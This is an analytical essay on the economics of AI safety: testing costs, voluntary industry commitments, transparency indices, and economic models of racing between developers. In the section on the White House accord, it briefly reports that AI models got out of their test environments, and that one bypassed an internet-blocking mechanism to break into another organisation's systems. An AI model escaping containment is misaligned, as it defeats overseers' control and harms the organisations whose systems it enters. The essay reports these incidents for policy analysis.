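Suppose a developer spends $3.8 million a year on two human trials, $0.4 million on a new benchmark, and $1 million on grading and reading logs with AI. If only the AI work gets cheaper, 5-fold a year, the total falls from $5.2 million to $4.4 million after one year and $4.24 million after two. It can't fall below $4.2 million, the cost of the trials and the benchmark. Similarly, cheaper turbines can't remove the installation costs that keep wind power expensive. The cost of running the tests on the best models is separate,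 and would rise at the trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

The cost of trials could fall too. The METR essay predicts that later trials will take less time to set up, now that a team has learned how to run one. A standard trial that the same team repeats every six months has some of the features that helped solar panels get cheaper. But a trial for a different danger needs a new design, and the essay predicts that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts will be much harder than the one with novices.

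A company that spends $50–100 million to train a model can afford a few million dollars for testing, but the delay may be harder to accept. Cheaper computing doesn't shorten an eight-week trial, and a developer that wants the result before launch has to hold back a finished model while its competitors release theirs.

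## What have AI companies adopted without being required to?

AI companies have adopted safety practices most widely when customers wanted the result. Training models on human feedback took OpenAI much more work than publishing a safety report would have, yet it was standard across the industry less than two years later. Most developers still don't publish their safety test results. Cost matters too, since leading companies have weakened their promise to stop development if a model looks too dangerous, which could be their most expensive promise to keep.

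### Training on human feedback

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining alone doesn't teach it to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3 often gave false, offensive or unhelpful answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treated this as a problem of alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend.

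OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. GPT-3 then answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and further training adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that scored higher. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

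The extra training used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second.) Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, has estimated that the human-feedback work made up 5–20% of the model's total cost when the labour of engineers and contractors is included.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with 135 times as many parameters. On tasks that required relying on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI had found that a method its researchers published as alignment work also pleased customers, at a much lower cost than building a bigger model.

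At first the training carried a safety tax, with InstructGPT doing worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training. They warned that developers might not adopt alignment methods with a high tax, and considered this one's low tax good news. By December 2023 the method was standard practice, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

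### Could other safety methods pay for themselves?

Some people in AI safety call a method like this an alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, and hope researchers can find more. A company that sells an AI research assistant, for example, needs accurate answers, so it has a commercial reason to split each question into small steps that users can check. A tool that shows why a model made a mistake could help developers improve their products as well as find hidden dangers. Companies often look only a few months ahead and may overlook such methods, so researchers could speed up adoption by testing and publicising them. A reputation for safety may also help a company recruit scarce staff.

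This argument works best for faults that customers notice. A customer can tell when a model ignores instructions, but can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. InstructGPT improved much more at following instructions than at refusing harmful ones. It usually followed instructions even when the result could harm someone. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

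Developers have since used human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, which helps them avoid scandals and lawsuits. But customers' wishes can conflict with safety. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, even if they would rather leave. Feedback from that business would train the model to keep them there.

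### Who publishes safety results

A developer that has already tested a model can publish the results for little more than the cost of writing them up. Many do so in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. If low cost were enough to spread this practice, we would expect nearly every developer to publish a system card with full safety results.

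*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 developers against 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and the companies could then supply corrections. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models.

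The standard for risks is slightly different because it also specifies when the developer has to test and publish. Some of the other nine developers may not have run the tests at all, which would have cost more than writing up the results. But Wan and colleagues also point to incentives. High scores on ability tests attract customers, while a published risk could help an injured customer sue. Only three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work, although good results would presumably have been useful advertising.

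The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Changes to the index could explain much of this fall, since 55 of the 100 questions were new, others were stricter, and the researchers scored some companies for the first time. The number of companies that agreed to report on their own practices also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the researchers contacted in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

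Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the companies that scored highest for transparency and had improved most since 2023. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. In 2023 they ranked first and second among the six companies that the index has covered every year, but by 2025 they ranked last and second to last.

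Public scores can miss information that companies share privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A government may therefore know more about a model than it did in 2023, even if the public knows less.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. They may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, so a rival would gain less from its methods than from those behind a frontier model. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little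 to gain from a very high one.

The gaps are larger for agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents had information in only one.

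Only four of the 30 agents had a system card that covered the agent itself. Many agents run on a model from another company, and their makers may think the model's system card is enough. But an agent can also click links, edit files and spend money, so it may be unsafe even if the model passed its tests.

By contrast, 25 of the 30 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects customers' data. A SOC 2 report requires an outside audit, so it costs more than publishing test results that a company already has. Business customers often ask for one before they buy, which is probably why agent makers adopted the more expensive practice more widely.

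### How safety practices have changed

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares five of the companies that the institute also graded in 2024, using the 2024 grades reported by United Nations University.

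| Company | Overall, 2024 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D | F |

Four of the five have improved since 2024, but OpenAI's grade slipped between the last two editions and xAI's fell sharply. Of the other four companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are only roughly comparable over time because the institute has added companies and indicators, including, in 2026, indicators on military use and serious incidents.

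The institute is also an advocacy group. Two of its 37 indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still be careful.

All nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Sharing information is usually cheaper, which fits the idea that companies adopt cheaper practices first. But nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so the low grades may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than the cost.

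### Which promises companies kept

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

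Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 received zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Developers have a strong private reason to prevent rivals from stealing their models, so some companies may have protected their weights without saying how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some of the 16 also did little model development, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them.

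Wan and colleagues later found that eight of the 13 developers they assessed disclosed basic security measures, partly because the transparency index had led some of them to reveal more. These companies could probably have disclosed this information earlier without weakening their security. Wang and colleagues fault the White House for creating no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success and require companies to report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

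At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the time of a summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework explains how a developer will measure and manage severe risks from its models. Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 have published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among six signers without one. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

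The companies in Seoul also made a much more demanding promise. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a model after spending a lot of money on it.

The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached their danger thresholds. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The frameworks also leave executives considerable freedom. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it isn't clear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, no procedure connects the danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

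### Does cost predict adoption?

The table sorts these practices by cost and private benefit. The descriptions of cost and benefit are rough judgements.

| Practice | Cost to the developer | Private benefit | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | About 2% of pretraining computing, plus labour | High, because users prefer the results | Standard by late 2023 |
| Publishing ability tests | Low | High, as advertising | 12 of 13 developers |
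| Testing for risks before release and publishing the results | Low to moderate | Low, with some legal risk | 4 of 13 developers |
| Meeting a compliance standard | Moderate | High, because business customers ask for it | All but 5 of 30 agents |
| Publishing an agent's safety results | Low if the tests exist | Low | None found for 25 of 30 agents |
| Publishing a safety framework | Low | Some, through reputation | 12 of 20 companies that promised one |
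| Pausing at a danger threshold | Potentially very high | Low | Four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges |

Cost alone predicts adoption poorly. Few companies publish safety results, even though doing so costs less than two of the most widely adopted practices. Private benefit predicts adoption better, although a benefit is easier to see once we know that companies adopted a practice. Hindsight affects the comparison between ability and risk results less, because the same companies wrote both kinds of report and we can identify the legal risk without knowing which they published.

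Cost matters more when a practice brings a company little benefit. The Seoul companies risked their reputations if they broke either of their public promises. Most published the document, which took little effort, while several of the largest backed away from the more demanding promise to stop. Making safety tools cheaper could therefore help spread practices that companies already have some reason to adopt. It would do much less to encourage a pause, because the main burden of a pause is lost time.

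### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

President Donald Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord followed incidents in which AI models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should establish:

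- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

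The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of these practices were already in place. Companies could sign without changing much, so their signatures alone are weak evidence of what they would do at a higher cost. Existing controls had also failed. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet.

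The outside audit improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no comparable check. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. Outsiders may so have the same difficulty that Wang and colleagues had in telling which companies kept their commitments.

Reactions differed even among supporters. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future laws, so a company that wants regulation might sign because voluntary standards could later become law. Others might sign partly to show that laws aren't necessary, if they dislike regulation.

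Governments including France and Canada, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They committed to some outside testing and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, and the United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call too. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for Google and Meta, since they were already expected to pay for outside audits under the accord. An alert about a serious incident mostly helps other companies and the public, and it may embarrass the company that sends it. But either company could also have had political reasons to stay out of an agreement that the US government hadn't joined.

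### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

Later in November, Amodei announced two Anthropic decisions that looked much more expensive. The company had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The cost is hard to estimate. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, so some of Anthropic's staff and computers stay in use. Pausing releases may cost more, because a finished model brings in little money until customers can use it. The public benefit of the training delay may be small too, since other developers can keep training their models.

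Anthropic may benefit from waiting. Better security protects its models from theft. Its misuse filters have annoyed customers by blocking innocent requests, and better filters would block fewer of them. The delay may also help Amodei politically. Basu says no one in the industry has argued more prominently than Amodei for slowing frontier development. Legislators may take that argument more seriously from a company that has already slowed down.

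Amodei and other managers may also believe that the delay is right. Ordinary shareholders have less power to stop a costly delay than they would at most companies, because a trust whose members can't directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board.

Earlier in the year, the Future of Life Institute had criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause, but Anthropic then chose to slow down anyway. A voluntary delay costs a company less than a binding promise because managers can decide when to start and how long to wait. That discretion also means the public can't count on another delay when waiting would be more expensive.

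### Voluntary conduct in the shadow of the law

Laws may explain some of this apparently voluntary behaviour, since a company that expects to need a safety framework soon loses little by publishing one early. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union has a code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

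Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European code were slightly more transparent than those that hadn't. The more transparent companies may have been more willing to sign, so we can't tell from this how much the code changed their behaviour. Transparency was highest on subjects such as terms of use, which companies publish partly to protect themselves in court.

Earlier promises are better evidence of what companies do without a mandate, but companies made even those with some expectation of regulation. In 2023, they told the White House that they would follow their commitments until rules on the same subjects took effect.

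## Does competition between AI companies cancel the gains from cheaper safety?

Competition probably cancels some of the gains from cheaper safety, but not all. A developer that can make a model safer for less money may keep the extra safety, or it may release a more capable and riskier model than it would have before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which racing developers offset about a quarter to a third of the gain. Cheaper tools do much less to encourage delay, because the main drawback of waiting is falling behind rivals.

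Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Many safety tools have become cheaper partly because computing and AI models have, but this also helps developers build more capable systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing gets cheaper for both purposes. In their model, each developer divides its computing between performance and safety:

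p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and p is the resulting performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive performance and safety work are, and α and β measure how quickly their results grow with more computing.

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a high safety tax. It can be zero or negative if only safe systems perform well, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they often crashed.

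A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if no developer causes a disaster, but a disaster harms them all.

If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing by c, the two equations imply that s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and the developer doubles both amounts. If θ is 0.5, s rises by about 19%. If θ is 1.5, s falls by about 16%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A developer that started with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would end up at 91.5% in the first case and 88.3% in the second.

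Real developers don't have to increase both amounts equally, but Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when identical developers chose the amounts that suited them best. Cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. They checked this numerically for many values but did not prove it.

We don't know which side of the line today's developers are on. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does. The answer probably also differs between safety practices. Anthropic reduced the computing power its misuse classifiers need even as its models improved, which suggests a low θ for screening. It seems higher for tests of dangerous abilities, which have become harder and more expensive as models have improved.

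In the model, the risk of disaster also depends heavily on rivalry. If one developer gets computing so cheaply that nobody else can compete, it can win while being careful, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so the leader gains nothing by improving its system beyond what it needs to win. A small discount for one developer can instead raise the chance of disaster.

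### How developers can spend a safety breakthrough

A better safety method can lead to more risk-taking because it makes each risk smaller, even if it doesn't directly improve performance. This is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Trager and four colleagues, describes how competition could cancel the gains from cheaper AI safety. In its scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to deploy a more capable system and get ahead of its rivals.

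In this model, a breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies that had limited performance for safety reasons can then push it further, and competition can cancel the whole safety gain. But companies eventually reach a point where more performance is too expensive to be practical, and they can no longer trade extra safety for it. Any further breakthrough then reduces risk.

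Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when developers are reckless, because such developers are already pushing performance as far as they can. If developers are fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only large ones are sure to help.

A breakthrough can even increase total risk in the model, but only under assumptions that the group thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice. The model assumes that safety research doesn't raise the limit on performance. This isn't always true, since training on human feedback was alignment work that also made AI models more useful.

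Competition isn't necessary for risk compensation. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that chooses how capable a system to deploy after other people have done the safety work. In the simplest version, the developer maximizes:

U = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

C is the system's capability, measured by its value to the developer, and S is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The constant k measures how much the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. The table shows what happens when k is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

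| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely if there is no limit, because the developer responds by deploying a much more capable system. With a limit, safety work first increases the risk and then reduces it. Trammell compares this to flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for many people to fly, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers have little to gain from a more reckless pilot.

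Trammell thinks compensation is usually only partial. A 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and the evidence is especially strong for racing drivers. Many other studies have found little or no compensation. People also take time to change their behaviour, so a new safety measure reduces risk at least for a while.

Trammell guesses that the effect is small for AI now because developers aren't holding back much, but that this could well change. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models is an example of holding back. Better misuse filters would make its existing products safer, but they would also end the pause and put more capable models into wide use, so the total risk could rise or fall.

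Evaluations are less likely than filters to cause this problem, because a filter that removes a danger gives a developer a reason to go ahead, while a test that reveals one gives it a reason to hold back. A test that is too reassuring can still encourage a developer to go ahead.

### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people to play rival technology companies online. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did.

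The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two companies split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

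| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices, from round 2 | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall. In the two riskier groups, both players would have done much better by always choosing Safe, but they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

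The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% group and looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are more tentative.

Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind caused unsafe choices is fairly weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, which means each step behind raised them by about a third. When the researchers left out participants' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

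The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players in a pair influence each other throughout a race, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the rival's choice, but it suggests that one company's risk-taking can spread to another.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The participants also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI developer can harm other people.

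The researchers didn't test cheaper safety, but the payoffs suggest it might have changed little. Choosing Safe cost 1 point per round, or about 9 points over an average race. If Safe had been free, participants who chose it would have saved those 9 points but still moved more slowly towards a 100-point prize.

### When customers reward safety

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. A chatbot cuts an agency's costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

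When the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount of safety data behind each chatbot is:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

In this formula, λ is the cost of each piece of data, b is how expensive mistakes are, β is how quickly training reduces them, and A is how much an agency's profit depends on its costs. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of data leads agencies to use 59% more of it, which cuts the cost of the remaining mistakes by 21%. Cheaper safety makes the product safer, and competition between agencies doesn't cancel the gain.

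Competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. A travel agency that makes fewer mistakes can take customers from its rivals, which helps the agency but not the industry. With three agencies selling fairly similar holidays, Tsoy's formulas imply about 41% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit. But adding rivals doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces each agency's profit and so its return on investing.

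The provider may invest too little in safety training. The training helps every customer, but the provider has to bargain over fees and can't collect the full value of the improvement.

Tsoy's model is consistent with the wide adoption of practices that business customers ask for. But it covers only ordinary mistakes and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It has only one AI provider, so the competition is between that provider's customers rather than between AI developers. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. Because profits don't reflect all the harm to consumers, even safety investment above the most profitable level may be less than is best for the public.

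### Why cheaper tools don't make delay cheap

A developer that delays a model gives its rivals time to overtake it. Gan models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the market. A catastrophe caused by any one developer would destroy the value of all three businesses.

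Developer n's chance of winning depends on when it and its rivals arrive:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

Tₙ is the month in which developer n arrives, the sum covers all three developers, and κ measures how much an early arrival matters. Gan's main estimate uses a κ of 0.075. With that value, each developer has a one-in-three chance if all three arrive together. If one arrives a year later than the other two, its chance falls to about 17%.

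This formula doesn't include the price of safety tools. A developer that got its classifiers and evaluations for free would still halve its chance of winning by waiting a year. Better tools might shorten the wait, for example by letting testers finish an eight-week trial in four, but each month of waiting would reduce the developer's chance of winning as much as before.

A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least:

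Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets the number of developers, N, at 3, the monthly discount rate, r, at 0.25%, and the winner's share of the industry's value, π, at 50%. This gives about 8.3% a month, almost all of it from the second term, the contest for the market. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a cut of this size lowers it by roughly 2 percentage points.

If one rule slowed all three developers equally, none would fall behind the others, and the rule could reflect the whole risk instead of each developer's share. An extra month would then be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 0.25%. In Gan's main estimate, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

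Gan also estimates what happens when safety research becomes more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability if developers don't speed up | Computing spent on capability research once they respond | Catastrophe probability once they respond | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
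| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Developers offset some of the improvement by racing faster, but they are still much safer than before. In the last row, they can't speed up further because the model reserves the other 5% of computing for safety. The same kind of limit makes safety breakthroughs reliable in the model from Modeling Cooperation.

One careful developer achieves only part of what a common rule would. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The White House Accord also doesn't change the incentive to race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

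*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a somewhat more hopeful view of better safety research. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster becomes possible when their technology gets ahead of safety. Faster safety progress makes them more likely to hold back, perhaps because pauses can be shorter. But even when safety can advance almost as fast as the technology, both firms may race because each expects the other to.

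### How solid are the racing numbers?

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% probability come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the value of κ that makes this their best option. The model is therefore not independent evidence of how strong the contest is.

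The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If arriving early matters half as much, developers spend only 8% of their computing on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If there are four developers instead of three, they spend 95% of their computing on it, and the probability rises to 81%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the starting risk is below about 12%, developers don't choose to spend half their computing on capability research at any value of κ.

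The model also leaves out sales to customers during the race. It therefore omits both the income a developer would lose by delaying a new AI model and the commercial rewards for safety that Tsoy describes.

### Do these models fit today's developers?

Developers seem to care about their position relative to rivals. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Some developers have also made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do, as we would expect if the main drawback of pausing is falling behind.

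It is less clear that arriving first would decide who wins. If customers can easily switch to a better model later, a delay does less harm to a company and κ is lower. κ is higher if an early lead lets a company use its own AI to speed up its research and pull further ahead. Gan's model gives early arrival an advantage only in the final contest, so it doesn't account for a lead that grows this way.

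All of these models also assume that developers weigh the costs and benefits of safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this is only sometimes true. A developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but feels rushed by a competitor will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A developer whose safety staff can bargain for changes up to some total cost will do the same, because the staff will ask for the most effective ones. In both cases, a cheaper method lets the developer achieve more safety.

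Some developers adopt safety measures to satisfy employees, outside assessors, governments or the public, who may have different ideas about what is dangerous. Such a developer will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. It may ignore a cheap and effective method that nobody has asked for, and pay for a less useful one that is easy to explain and check.

Redwood Research expects both situations to occur as AI becomes more dangerous. It still considers low cost important, because a few concerned employees may be able to introduce cheap methods at a company that wouldn't accept expensive ones. Those employees would be much less likely to get a release delayed, since a delay could put the company behind its competitors.

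## Where is policy still needed, and what kind?

AI safety still needs policy where a practice mainly protects people other than the developer, especially if it requires delay. The right kind of policy depends on the obstacle. Public money can help when a practice is too expensive at first, and disclosure rules can help when customers can't tell how safe a product is. When a practice mostly benefits outsiders, the developer needs a reason to take their losses into account, such as liability, an insurance premium or a legal requirement. California and the European Union already make large developers report on their safety work, but there is little evidence yet that this has changed how developers test their models.

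### Paying for the early costs

Arbel proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on diseases with too few patients for treatments to be profitable. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs over the following decades. The law also protected each drug from competition for seven years, so the tax credit wasn't the only reason companies developed them.

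Leading AI companies don't lack money, and neither did the drug companies. Arbel wants the credit to change how AI companies divide their money. He points out that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1–2%.

The main difficulty with subsidizing safety research is telling it apart from work that makes models more capable. Training on human feedback made models both safer and more capable, and scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. A company could therefore claim a tax credit for work it had already planned. Arbel argues that companies have no reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy to capabilities, since they already have every reason to invest in them, but claiming the credit for planned work doesn't require diverting anything. If a developer already spends $500 million a year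 on human feedback and calls it safety research, a 20% credit costs taxpayers $100 million and buys no extra safety. Auditors can check that the work took place, but they can't easily tell whether the company would have done it anyway.

A purchase guarantee avoids some of this waste because the government pays only for a result. For example, a government could promise to buy a biology test that correctly predicts how well novices will do in a laboratory. It would have to define success in advance, which is much easier for such a test than for an interpretability tool meant to find problems nobody has thought of.

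Arbel's own version is an "AI Safety Charter", under which developers that lead on safety would get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. He also suggests patents on safety methods, requiring their holders to license them to everyone at modest rates. Patents would reward inventors, but developers now copy each other's published methods for free, as Google did with probes, and even a small royalty could slow that copying.

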